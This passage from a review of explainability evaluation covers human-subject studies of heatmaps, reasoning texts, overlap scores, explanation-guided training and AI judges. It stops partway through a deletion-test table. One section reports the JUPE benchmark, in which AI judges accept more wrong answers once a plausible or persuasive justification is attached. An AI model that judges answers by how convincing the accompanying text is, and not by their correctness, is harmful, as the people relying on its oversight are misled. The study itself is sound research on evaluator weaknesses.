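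The misleading sentences lowered the strong model's own score from 0.79 to 0.66, so participants could rely less on what they thought was true. Those who saw gradients still gave the true answer more often than the model's answer. Those who saw integrated gradients gave the model's answer more often and predicted the model slightly better. Gradients therefore did better only for one unusual model with a very simple rule, not every time beliefs became less useful.

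The groups were also small. Each of the twelve combinations of model, passage and explanation had different participants, so each pair of numbers in the table comes from about ten people. A few careless workers could have changed a result. Participants without explanations gave the true answer to fewer than half of the questions, which suggests that some weren't trying very hard.

### Choosing the better of two models

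In another experiment, González and colleagues showed 48 participants the highlighted words from two models side by side and asked which model would perform better on new questions. One comparison paired the strong model with the odd one. The other paired the strong model with a smaller version of BERT that had learned the same task but scored about 20 points lower.

| Comparison | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
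|---|---|---|
| Strong and odd | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Strong and medium | 0.85 | 0.52 |

Both methods passed the easy comparison, with no significant difference between them. A viewer could solve that comparison by rejecting the model whose highlighted words made no sense. When both models behaved roughly as people expect, participants who saw integrated gradients did no better than chance. About half of their comments were complaints that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15% of the comments on gradients.

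Earlier studies of this kind each compared only a model that clearly matched human intuition with one that clearly didn't. That comparison alone would not have shown the large difference between the methods in González and colleagues' experiment.

The result doesn't show that integrated gradients describes these models less accurately. Two models can find answers in a similar way even if one makes more mistakes, and faithful explanations of them would then look alike. González and colleagues leave open whether integrated gradients was more faithful. If it was, an engineer might have made sense of words that crowd workers found irrelevant.

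### Believing explanations of wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger set of experiments with pictures. Their 19 studies had 50 participants each, 950 in total, again from Mechanical Turk. On average, they had only heard of machine learning or knew the basics.

Kim and colleagues tested Grad-CAM and three models with built-in explanations. BagNet collects evidence for each class from small regions of the image, displays it as a heatmap, and predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest sum. ProtoPNet compares regions of the image with prototypes, which are patches of training images that it has learned as typical of a class. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether the image contains one of them. The full explanations from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so the participants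 saw simplified versions.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the correct class, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

Kim and colleagues hid the class names in both tasks. Otherwise, a participant who saw a photograph of a cat and the labels "cat", "sofa", "lamp" and "dog" could choose "cat" without looking at any heatmap. The researchers also used the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, because most people can't tell its species apart and so have no strong expectation about the answer. They tested Grad-CAM and BagNet on ImageNet as well.

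The "believed" columns come from the agreement task and the "chose correctly" columns from the distinction task:

| Method and images | Believed, model right | Believed, model wrong | Chose correctly, model right | Chose correctly, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
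| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

On average, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing, and they chose the correct class about 40% of the time. If half of a model's predictions are correct, someone who believes a bird prediction after seeing its Grad-CAM heatmap will be right 52% of the time. With ProtoPNet, which did best by this measure, the figure is only 58%.

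Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. The participants had no opinion about the birds, so the belief they were confirming would have to be that the model is right. The pattern resembles the one in syllogisms, in that people tended to say yes and were poor at telling good cases from bad. But the experiment had no group without explanations, because with the labels hidden such a group would have had nothing to judge. So we can't tell how much of this tendency the explanations caused. People who are used to software that mostly works might have believed most predictions without them.

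Participants in the Grad-CAM and BagNet studies were also asked which class the model had predicted. When the model misidentified a bird, participants who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps named the model's prediction 53.6% of the time but the correct species only 26.4%. The heatmaps gave them some idea of what the model had predicted but almost no idea whether the prediction was right.

Kim and colleagues repeated the ImageNet studies with the true class name on display. When the model was right, success in the distinction task fell from 51.2% to 49.2% for Grad-CAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% for BagNet. They suggest that the name made people prefer heatmaps that covered the named object, even when another heatmap was the better guide. These drops are weak evidence that belief interferes with judgement, because individual scores varied so much that differences this small could easily be due to chance.

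Participants also thought they understood the methods better than their results justified. They rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after learning how they had done. Several said they had expected to do better, and none said they had expected to do worse. They still valued explanations. Before switching to a model without them, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk uses such as driving.

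### Reading a model's reasoning

Prior beliefs also affect how people read written explanations. Since about 2024, many language models have written out reasoning steps before answering, and people often take these steps as an account of how the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which steps influenced which others.

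Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solved 15 school maths problems. The researchers then deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and let the model rewrite a later sentence, the target. If the target's meaning changed, the target depended on the deleted sentence. Participants saw the target and four earlier sentences, and had to find the one the target depended on. As a hint, they also saw how the target would begin without that sentence.

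The 80 participants all had a university degree and could earn a bonus for doing well. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. On half of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but this popular choice was right only 40% of the time. Participants agreed much more than they would have by chance, which suggests that they shared expectations about how reasoning works.

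In one problem, a man runs several sprints a week, and the target sentence says that each sprint is 60 metres. The sentence that mattered was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, although an earlier sentence gives the same distance and so looks like the source.

Choosing the sentence with the number was reasonable, but the distance is also in the problem itself, so the model could still find it after that sentence was deleted. Levy and colleagues count a sentence as influential only if deleting it alone changes the target, so a fact that appears twice may count as having no influence in either place. Some of the readers' apparent mistakes may therefore come from this definition. Even so, readers can't tell by reading what would have happened if the model had not written a particular sentence.

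Participants were right 37.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% of the time for Qwen-3. Random clicking would have given about 25%, so people's expectations may have led them away from the answer for Qwen-3.

### Experts, beginners and people with different backgrounds

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares how people at three levels of expertise rated explanations of two systems. Beginners gave the highest ratings and experts the lowest. The gap was 0.65 points for one system. For the other, beginners rated faithfulness 4.19 on average and experts rated it 3.87.

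A beginner can hardly know whether an explanation is faithful, and an expert can't tell from the explanation alone either. The experts' lower ratings show that they had stricter standards, but not that they were better at telling accurate explanations from inaccurate ones, just as someone who rejects more syllogisms isn't necessarily better at logic. The experts also disagreed more with each other, especially about trustworthiness and usefulness, so a small expert panel's verdict could depend on who is on it.

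Levy and colleagues could measure accuracy because their questions had right answers, and they found no benefit from expertise. Participants with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics got 28% right, and the others got 30%. Participants did not do significantly better or worse if they had a master's degree, used AI often, knew about reasoning text, spent longer on a question or expected to do well. However, they did not have to be specialists in language models, so the study is weak evidence of how such specialists would perform.

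Knowledge of the subject may affect a viewer's verdict differently from knowledge of the model. A birdwatcher has firm beliefs about which field marks identify a species, so hiding the labels would not keep these beliefs out of the test. These beliefs might help the birdwatcher spot a meaningless heatmap that a beginner would accept, while an engineer who knows how such networks behave might be more willing to accept a heatmap that highlights the background. Kim and colleagues would like to see tests with bird experts, because they would be the ones using such a system.

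According to work cited by Dembinsky and colleagues, ratings of the same explanation also vary with the participant's culture (Peters and Carman) and with the task (Franklin and Lagnado). This variation is hard to explain if ratings measure faithfulness, since the explanation and the model are the same for everyone.

### Judging a prediction and judging a method

Most of these participants decided whether a prediction was right, which answer a model would give or which of two models was better, rather than judging an explanation method directly. Researchers then used these decisions to compare methods. A belief that changes the decisions can therefore change the comparison, as it did for integrated gradients and the gradient. But a method's score in such a test can differ from its faithfulness even when viewers have no relevant beliefs.

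For example, a method that highlighted the words a reading-comprehension model was about to select would let participants predict every answer, without explaining why the model selected those words. A similar effect may have helped participants in the forward-prediction experiment, where integrated gradients raised the share of true answers from 0.46 to 0.88 with the strong model. The highlighted words probably included the model's answer, which was usually correct, so participants no longer had to search the passage for it.

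Hase and Bansal showed explanations only during training and removed them for the test, so participants couldn't read the answer off the explanation. González and colleagues object that participants can't learn how a model behaves from so few examples, so they rely on their prior beliefs instead.

A faithful explanation can also score badly. BagNet's heatmaps show the evidence the model adds up to make its prediction, so participants only had to find the heatmap with the most red to identify the model's choice. For birds, they did this 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The heatmaps for the leading classes evidently looked too similar for people to rank by eye. This is a defect if people have to use the heatmaps, even though they correctly show what the model computed.

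*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) comes closer to recording verdicts on methods. Its 25 participants, graduate students, researchers and people who work with data in industry, compared conflicting explanations of a neural network that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. When asked which explanation they would rely on, they gave three main kinds of reason:

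- The method had a better theory behind it or was more recent (33%).
- The explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP suit data in tables (23%).

LIME, like SHAP, works by running the model on altered inputs. One participant who appealed to intuition thought it unlikely that all the features had contributed, but the network had only seven and could well have used them all. This is belief bias in a direct judgement of an explanation, although the sample is too small to show how common it is. The participants who cited theory or publication date weren't judging the picture, but they had not checked either method against this network.

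Of 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five did not know how to resolve them, and two suggested measuring fidelity or something similar.

*On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) had participants mark the regions of a painting that they considered relevant to a term such as "Virgin Mary", then rank heatmaps from seven methods. The ranking suits the study's purpose, which was to find out how well the heatmaps matched human perception. It would be a poor test of faithfulness, because participants had just marked the regions they expected a heatmap to highlight.

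*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) instead withheld the expected answer until participants had submitted their own. Its 200 participants, from 21 countries, saw heatmaps for photographs that each contained at least two different objects, but didn't know which text prompt had produced each heatmap. If a method highlighted the most prominent object regardless of the prompt, participants couldn't use its heatmaps to tell the targets apart. The design is therefore a better test of whether a heatmap depends on the prompt, but not of whether the heatmap shows how the model processed the prompt.

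Viewers' prior beliefs can affect their verdicts most when they are asked whether an explanation is reasonable. Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025), in *LLEXICORP*, used a language model to turn information about an image classifier's internal features into prose. In one example, a feature that the system had described as wooden sticks responded to the French fries in a photograph of a cheeseburger. The language model wrote that the fries reinforced the classifier's confidence because they commonly accompany cheeseburgers. This makes sense to anyone who knows that burgers often come with fries, whether or not the classifier had learned that association.

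Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers about explanations of eight other photographs, drawn at random. The volunteers judged 67% of the explanations of individual features reasonable and 65% useful for understanding the prediction. They found most of the text convincing, but could not check it against the classifier. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes a similar problem with explanations that language models give of their own answers. These explanations score highly for plausibility partly because researchers measure it by human ratings or by similarity to human explanations.

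### Why people still have to take part

These problems don't justify leaving people out of the evaluation when an explanation is meant to help them. Dembinsky and colleagues review automatic measures but still call human evaluation the gold standard for finding out whether explanations help people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats usefulness and faithfulness separately, and includes a user study of how explanations help people check an AI system's decisions about facts.

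The task participants perform matters more than whether a study includes them. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) divided 166 technology graduates into three groups and showed each group heatmaps from either Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. Participants looked at three heatmaps at a time and estimated how often an image classifier was right about a class of objects. They then rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the heatmaps and the classifier.

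| Method | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Average error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 3.98 | 18.1 points |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.91 | 20.3 points |
| LIME | 3.87 | 21.3 points |

Ratings of satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between methods. Guided backpropagation did as well as the others, although its maps can stay almost the same when random numbers replace a network's weights. Kares and colleagues had originally predicted that viewers would prefer it, because they thought human perception favours edges over surfaces. But participants with Grad-CAM estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly more closely than either of the other groups, although they were still off by 18 points on average.

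A researcher would learn more from these estimates than from the ratings about whether heatmaps help people assess a classifier, and no calculation on the heatmaps alone could have produced them. Such a study can also be inexpensive. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for one of their Grad-CAM studies with 50 participants, and say the main obstacle is usually the time and skill it takes to design the task.

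## Scores and AI judges that inherit human expectations

Even a cheap study needs participants, whose answers vary, so many researchers calculate a score instead. The score looks objective because anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same number. But many scores measure how well an explanation agrees with an answer that someone supplied earlier, such as an outline of the cat in a photograph. Researchers who use such a score judge every method by that person's expectation.

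Nauta and colleagues call this kind of agreement coherence, which corresponds to plausibility in this report. Among the papers that introduced an explanation method and evaluated it quantitatively, coherence was one of the two properties measured most often, both ahead of faithfulness. Their review's catalogue of tests lists about 60 papers that compared explanations with an expected answer from domain knowledge, and five that randomised the model's weights. Part of this gap exists because the catalogue covers 2014 to 2020 and the randomisation test appeared in 2018.

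Nauta and colleagues also cite Petsiuk and co-authors, who wanted to keep people out of the evaluation so that it would reflect how the classifier processes the problem rather than how a person sees it. A score based on a human outline still depends on the judgment of whoever drew the outline, even though no person is involved when the program computes the score.

### Overlap with an outlined object

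The most common overlap score is intersection over union (IoU). If $H$ is the set of pixels that the heatmap highlights and $G$ is the set of pixels inside the object's outline, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap G|}{|H \cup G|}$$

The score is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. A heatmap has many shades, so someone also has to choose the brightness at which a pixel counts as highlighted.

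Suppose a photograph of a cat on a sofa is divided into 36 squares, and the cat covers 12 of them. The table shows the scores of four invented heatmaps.

| The network relies on | The heatmap | Squares highlighted | Of these, on the cat | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the sofa | is faithful | 9 | 0 | 0/21 = 0 |
| the sofa | traces the cat anyway | 12 | 10 | 10/14 = 0.71 |
| the cat's ears | is faithful | 2 | 2 | 2/12 = 0.17 |
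| anything | covers the whole photograph | 36 | 12 | 12/36 = 0.33 |

The faithful map of the sofa gets the lowest possible score, and the wrong map of the same network gets the highest score in the table. A faithful map can also score poorly when the network does use the cat. The map of the ears scores half as much as one that highlights everything, because IoU rewards a heatmap for covering the whole animal, even though a network may need only a small part of it.

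The pointing game avoids this second problem. It uses only the brightest pixel of each heatmap and counts a hit if that pixel lies inside the outline. The score is the share of hits over many photographs. The map of the ears would now be a hit, but the map of the sofa would still be a miss. A program that always pointed to the middle of the photograph would score well on any dataset where most pictures show one centred object.

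Measuring the share of the heatmap that falls inside the outline again gives full marks to the ears and none to the sofa.

A method whose maps keep missing the object may be suspect, because accurate networks probably do rely on the object in most photographs. But these scores, like judgement by eye, catch only the methods whose maps look wrong.

Nauta and colleagues also class agreement between explanation methods as coherence. If the established methods tend to trace objects, a new method gets a good score for tracing them too.

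### Where people look and what they write

An outline shows where an object is, but not which parts of the picture a person would use to answer a question, so some researchers use records of human attention. To build the VQA-HAT dataset, Das and co-authors gave people a blurred photograph and a question about it, and recorded which regions they sharpened to find the answer.

Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, used these records to test a new explanation method for vision-language models, which take a picture and a text and write a reply. One of the scores was normalised scanpath saliency:

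$$\mathrm{NSS} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B}\frac{R_p - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_p$ is the heatmap's value at location $p$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the heatmap's mean and standard deviation, and $B$ contains the 5% of locations where human attention was strongest. A score of 1 means that the heatmap's average value at those locations is one standard deviation above its overall mean. GLIMPSE scored 1.01, the next best method 0.59 and Grad-CAM 0.27. The rank correlations with the human maps were 0.25, 0.17 and 0.02.

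Shen warns that such scores can penalise an explanation for showing valid evidence that people didn't use. In one example, when asked what type of court a photograph showed, people concentrated on the tennis player. The model correctly answered that it was a clay court, and its GLIMPSE map highlighted the orange surface and the lines. In another, when asked whether some rowers were going forward or backward, people looked at the boat. The model again answered correctly, and its map highlighted the oars and the splash. Both maps had negative agreement scores.

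The court example is convincing because the surface obviously answers the question. But this is still a judgement of plausibility, though it rests on a better expectation than the human map does. Testing whether the model used the surface would require changing the surface and asking again. Shen removed highlighted patches across the dataset and found that GLIMPSE's patches mattered more to the model's replies than those of the rival methods. This supports the method in general but doesn't settle these two cases.

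The human maps did slightly better than GLIMPSE in the same test, although the people who made them knew nothing about the model. So this model depends heavily on regions that people also use. This is the best argument for treating human attention as a rough guide to what the model uses, but the average doesn't show which photographs it is wrong about.

Agreement with people is an even weaker basis for conclusions about the models themselves. An earlier study found a rank correlation of −0.20 on VQA-HAT and concluded that vision-language models attend to different regions from people. Shen attributes that result to the explanation method, since GLIMPSE reached +0.25, but also notes that the two studies used different models and perhaps different questions. If researchers choose between the methods by picking the one with the higher score, they will conclude that models attend to the same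 regions as people, whether or not the models actually do.

The preference can also shape the method. Shen compared versions of GLIMPSE by the same two agreement scores, so the comparison shows which design best matches human attention on these photographs. For example, GLIMPSE's NSS fell from 1.01 to −0.21 without a weighting that favours the model's later layers.

The equivalent score for explanations in words is their similarity to an explanation that a person wrote. In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a small language model to explain classifiers that take both pictures and text. One version learned only to imitate human explanations, while the other, CAuSE, also had to reproduce the classifier's outputs, including those it gave after the researchers had swapped some of the classifier's internal values.

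In one example, the classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a storm was going on. The imitating version explained that the answer was in the sky above the clouds, which resembles what a person had written. CAuSE wrote "yes because it is black and white". If that is true, the classifier was using the lack of colour as a shortcut, and CAuSE's explanation is much more useful to a developer. But it has little in common with the human text, so it gets a lower plausibility score.

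Human raters preferred the explanations that scored lower. On this dataset, with a classifier built from Qwen-VL, the imitating version had a word overlap of 0.31 with the human explanations, and CAuSE had 0.23. Two annotators then rated a sample without consulting the human explanations, judging only whether the text gave a coherent reason for the classifier's answer. They gave CAuSE 2.53 out of 5 and the imitating version 1.90. Similarity to one person's explanation is therefore not a reliable measure even of what other people find reasonable.

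Neither result proves that the classifier relied on the missing colour. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues measured faithfulness mainly by whether the explainer gave the same answer as the classifier, which it can do while giving the wrong reason. Running the classifier on a colour copy of the photograph would have directly tested whether it relied on colour.

### Choosing plausibility because perturbation is difficult

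Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, measured plausibility for a practical reason. They wanted a heatmap for each word in a model's caption, but when a faithfulness test hides part of the photograph, the model may write a different caption that lacks the word being tested. Li and colleagues concluded that comparing the model's confidence before and after would be invalid, and that rerunning the model for every word and region would require too much computation.

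They used two overlap scores instead. For a word such as "fork", they calculated the IoU between its heatmap and an outline of the fork. For function words such as "the" and "and", they measured how much of the heatmap stayed dark, assuming that nothing in a photograph corresponds to these words. They then combined the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. One older method left almost everything dark and scored 96.5% on function words but only 5.7% on objects, which gives it a combined score of about 11%.

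The rule for function words is an expectation about how the model works. Shen has a different expectation, and reports that function words often produce clean and meaningful heatmaps because they matter a great deal when a model writes one word after another. A method that showed this accurately would score lower under Li and colleagues' rule. Nobody can say which expectation is right without knowing what the model does when it writes "the".

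The method Li and colleagues propose also fits their score closely. They noticed that the ordinary heatmap for "fork" also lit up the plate, because the caption had already mentioned a plate. Their method estimates this interference from the earlier words and subtracts it. Across seven models and three datasets, its combined scores ranged from 31% to 41%, compared with 24% to 34% for an older method without the subtraction. But forks and plates often appear together, and a model may well write "fork" partly because of the plate in the image. In that case, the subtraction raises the score by removing a real influence on the model's output from the heatmap.

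Shen avoided the difficulty of comparing new text after each perturbation by keeping the model's original reply and measuring how probable it remained as patches of the picture were removed. This still takes many runs and shows only how the model responds to damaged pictures, but it does measure the model's behavior, which comparison with an outline of a fork cannot do.

### Training networks to produce the expected heatmap

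If agreement with an outline showed that a network used the right evidence, training the network to agree should make it use that evidence. Explanation-guided learning tries this. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

The second term is large when the network's heatmap differs from what a person marked as relevant, and $\lambda$ determines how much this counts.

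Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested the idea on images with built-in shortcuts. They pasted pictures of clothes onto small photographs and trained networks to name the garment. Depending on the version, a coloured square in the corner, the background or an overall colour tint usually matched the label. They then measured accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer helped. They also showed the networks the garment and the shortcut separately, to see directly which one the networks could use.

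Penalties on the heatmap raised the share of attribution inside the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy without the helpful shortcut rose by at most 1.6 points. Even that small gain may be an overestimate, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for the best accuracy on this same test.

Changing the training images worked better than training on heatmaps. When the networks also trained on altered images, such as pictures of the garment without its surroundings, accuracy rose by up to 4.8 points on average. These networks relied more on the garment, yet their heatmaps improved less than those of the networks trained on heatmaps. A researcher who ranked the training methods by how well the heatmaps matched the outlines would have picked the less effective ones.

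The penalties used the plain gradient as the explanation. The heatmaps improved most for the gradient and two related methods, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and less consistently for methods that alter the input (occlusion, LIME and SHAP). This suggests that the training changed the gradient-based explanations more than the network's behaviour.

Faithfulness didn't rise with plausibility either. In the version with the strongest link between the coloured square and the label, one combination of training methods raised accuracy, made the network rely more on the garment, and moved the heatmaps onto the garment, but the faithfulness scores fell. Dembinsky and colleagues think the heatmaps had shifted towards the garment more than the network's reliance had. Before this training, the heatmaps had highlighted the coloured square, which looked implausible but correctly showed what the network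 was using.

Dembinsky and colleagues relate the result to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The shortcuts were artificial, and the faithfulness score depends on how the test alters the image, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to real data. They don't reject explanation-guided learning altogether. They cite work on cracks in materials that used the physical stress around the crack tip as its target, which is better founded than an object's outline.

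### When plausibility is the right thing to measure

A plausibility score is appropriate when the outline is the right answer. Li and colleagues, for example, suggest using their heatmaps to locate objects in photographs. Someone who needs to find the fork doesn't care whether the model also used the plate, and IoU measures how well the software finds the fork.

A developer can also use overlap to study a network once other tests have shown that the explanation method is faithful. A low score then suggests that the network relies on something outside the object, so the developer can look for a shortcut.

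*From Plausible to Actionable* suggests treating a language model's written explanation of its own answer as an argument for a person to examine. A medical system could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor can check such an argument against the patient's records, so it can be useful even if the model reached its conclusion in some other way. But it shouldn't then be presented as a report of the model's reasoning, and the paper warns that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

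Even where plausibility is the aim, the paper criticises how researchers measure it. A lay reader may be impressed by technical terms in a diagnosis that a doctor would recognise as nonsense, so the rating depends on who gives it. People who agree that a post is hate speech may also give different reasons. If researchers compare a model's explanation with only one of these reasons, they treat the others as mistakes.

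### Replacing the human rater with an AI model

Human ratings are slow to collect, so researchers increasingly use a language model instead. They usually check a sample of the model's ratings against human ones and, if the two agree well enough, use the model to rate the rest.

In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) asked four multimodal models, which accept pictures and text, to classify photographs of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects after seeing a few labelled examples. The models also explained their answers in formats ranging from ordinary sentences to formal logic. A fifth model, GPT-5 thinking mini, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including whether it was easy to understand, whether its claims matched the picture, and whether it named features that set the chosen class apart from the others.

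None of the nine scores measures faithfulness, so an explanation could get full marks for correctly describing a flower's petals even if the model had recognised the flower by its leaves.

To validate the judge, three researchers rated 192 of the 4,608 explanations, with two researchers rating each explanation. The rank correlation between the judge's ratings and the average human ratings was above 0.60 for six of the nine scores. It was 0.74 for covering the important parts of the picture and 0.66 for naming distinctive features, but only 0.38 for avoiding false claims about the picture. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues attribute the low correlation for false claims to a lack of variation, since most explanations scored close to 5.

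These correlations show that the judge can replace the three researchers on most of the scores, but they don't rule out that it shares some of their biases, because a judge that copied those biases would agree with the researchers even more. If people prefer explanations that mention a cat's ears, a judge that also prefers ears will pass the validation, and one that rewards an accurate mention of the sofa will look unreliable.

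A high correlation with human ratings also says surprisingly little about anything else the ratings might stand for. Let $r_{JH}$ be the correlation between judge and humans, and $r_{HF}$ the correlation between human ratings and faithfulness. The correlation between the judge and faithfulness can then lie anywhere in the range

$$r_{JH}\,r_{HF} \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_{JH}^2)(1 - r_{HF}^2)}$$

For distinctive features, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings. Even on the generous assumption that human ratings had a correlation of 0.5 with faithfulness, the judge's correlation with faithfulness could be anything from −0.32 to 0.98.

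A more specific problem with the human ratings in this study is that raters saw a green border around the picture if the model's answer was correct and a red one if it was wrong. One of the main findings was that explanations with distinctive features tended to accompany correct answers. This may be because a model that picks out the right features also gets the answer right, but raters may also have been less willing to call features distinctive when they saw a red border. The AI judge didn't receive the correct answer, but it could often have recognised the flower or the dog itself. The correctness of the answer could therefore have influenced both sets of ratings, so their agreement can't rule out this bias.

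The judge also relied on prior knowledge of the classes, because it saw only the photograph to be classified and not the labelled examples that the model had used. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues tested whether this mattered by running another judge with and without the examples. Its ratings for distinctive features had a rank correlation of 0.63 between the two conditions, and the average hardly changed. They conclude that a judge's prior knowledge is good enough for these familiar datasets. But if all the example photographs of one flower had been taken against a wall, and the model used the wall to classify it, a judge relying on prior knowledge would expect the model to use the petals, as a botanist would.

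### JUPE and the effect of a plausible text

A judge may also be too easily convinced. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites several studies in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI judges have the same weakness. Its benchmark, JUPE, contains questions about medical images, charts, and photographs that tend to make models describe things that aren't there.

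In the main experiment, another model had answered 180 questions, 96 of them wrongly. Fourteen AI judges saw the image, the question and the answer, and rated the answer as definitely correct, probably correct, probably incorrect or definitely incorrect. Cai and colleagues then added a text supporting the answer and kept everything else the same. This text was a short justification, the step-by-step reasoning that had come with the answer, or an argument written with one of 41 persuasion techniques.

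| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges already accepted more than half of the wrong answers when these came without an explanation, and about 70% when they came with one. Explanations meant to persuade had no more effect than plain justifications. Judges also accepted 36% to 39% of the answers they had themselves called definitely incorrect when the same answers came with a plausible text.

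The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, so it isn't obvious whether the explanations made them worse at the task or only more lenient. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that a judge gives each answer an internal strength, that the strengths of correct and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves, and that the judge accepts every answer above some threshold. Discriminability, $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If $W$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, $C$ the share of correct answers that it rejects, and $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve, then

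$$d' = z(W) - z(C), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(W) + z(C)]$$

A higher $d'$ means the judge is better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and a lower $c$ means it is more willing to accept any answer. With the average rates from the table, a plain justification raises $d'$ from 0.54 to 0.61 and lowers $c$ from −0.46 to −0.84.

Cai and colleagues calculated the criterion and discriminability for each judge and averaged the changes. The criterion fell by 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the type of text, and fell for 12 of the 14 judges. Discriminability changed by 0.04 to 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. People show much the same pattern when they judge syllogisms with believable conclusions.

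Overall accuracy barely reflects this shift. It fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because accepting more correct answers offset most of the loss from missing more wrong ones. A researcher who validated a judge by accuracy alone would hardly notice that it had stopped catching many errors. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for correct and wrong answers separately.

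The content of the text mattered, not just its presence. Empty text in the form of an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, and reasoning copied from a different question made them much stricter. But across the 41 techniques, ratings of how rhetorical the texts were did not correlate with their effect.

The effect was strongest in the eight open models, which on average rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often when they saw an explanation. Two of the six proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected wrong answers more often with an explanation. But Luna rejected them less often on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, so the effect on Luna depended on the task.

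Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from accepting wrong ones. On 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93% correctly by themselves but rejected only 84% of the deliberately wrong answers. When those answers came with persuasive arguments, they rejected 77%. Telling the judges to be conservative, or to solve the problem before judging, helped on average but not reliably. The instruction to be conservative raised one model's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by one point.

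All of these judges assessed whether an answer was right, with a text beside it, and they could check the answer against the image. They didn't have to assess heatmaps or decide whether an explanation was faithful. An AI judge that rates a heatmap, like a human viewer, has nothing comparable to check it against, so it is probably no harder to mislead than they were. JUPE doesn't test this.

The study's closest thing to a visual explanation was a red box around the object that the answer named. On the separate set of photographs, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with a plain justification. When Cai and colleagues added the box to the justification, the judges rejected 50.3%. The box marked the object's location correctly, even though the object was the wrong answer to the question.

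## Test problems whose correct explanation is known in advance

With both object outlines and AI judges, the answer comes from outside the network. Researchers can avoid this by changing the input and recording how the network responds. The best-known tests of this kind are deletion and insertion.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes the pixels with the highest attribution first and reruns the network after each step. If the heatmap highlighted pixels that the network needs, the score for "cat" drops quickly. An insertion test starts from a grey image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so the score should rise quickly. Researchers usually summarise the result as the area under the score curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

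If the network relies on the sofa, removing the sofa lowers the score, so a heatmap that highlights the sofa will do well. This means nobody has to decide in advance whether the network should use the cat or the sofa.

Mamalakis and colleagues point out that these tests show which of several methods found the more important features, but not whether that method found the most important ones. Suppose a network's score of 10 is the sum of contributions from four patches of a photograph, worth 5, 3, 1 and 1. The table compares two invented methods with the correct order.

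| Order in which the patches are removed | Score at each step | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: 5, 3, 1, 1 | 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 18 |
| Method A: 3, 1, 5, 1 | 10, 7, 6, 1, 0 | 24 |
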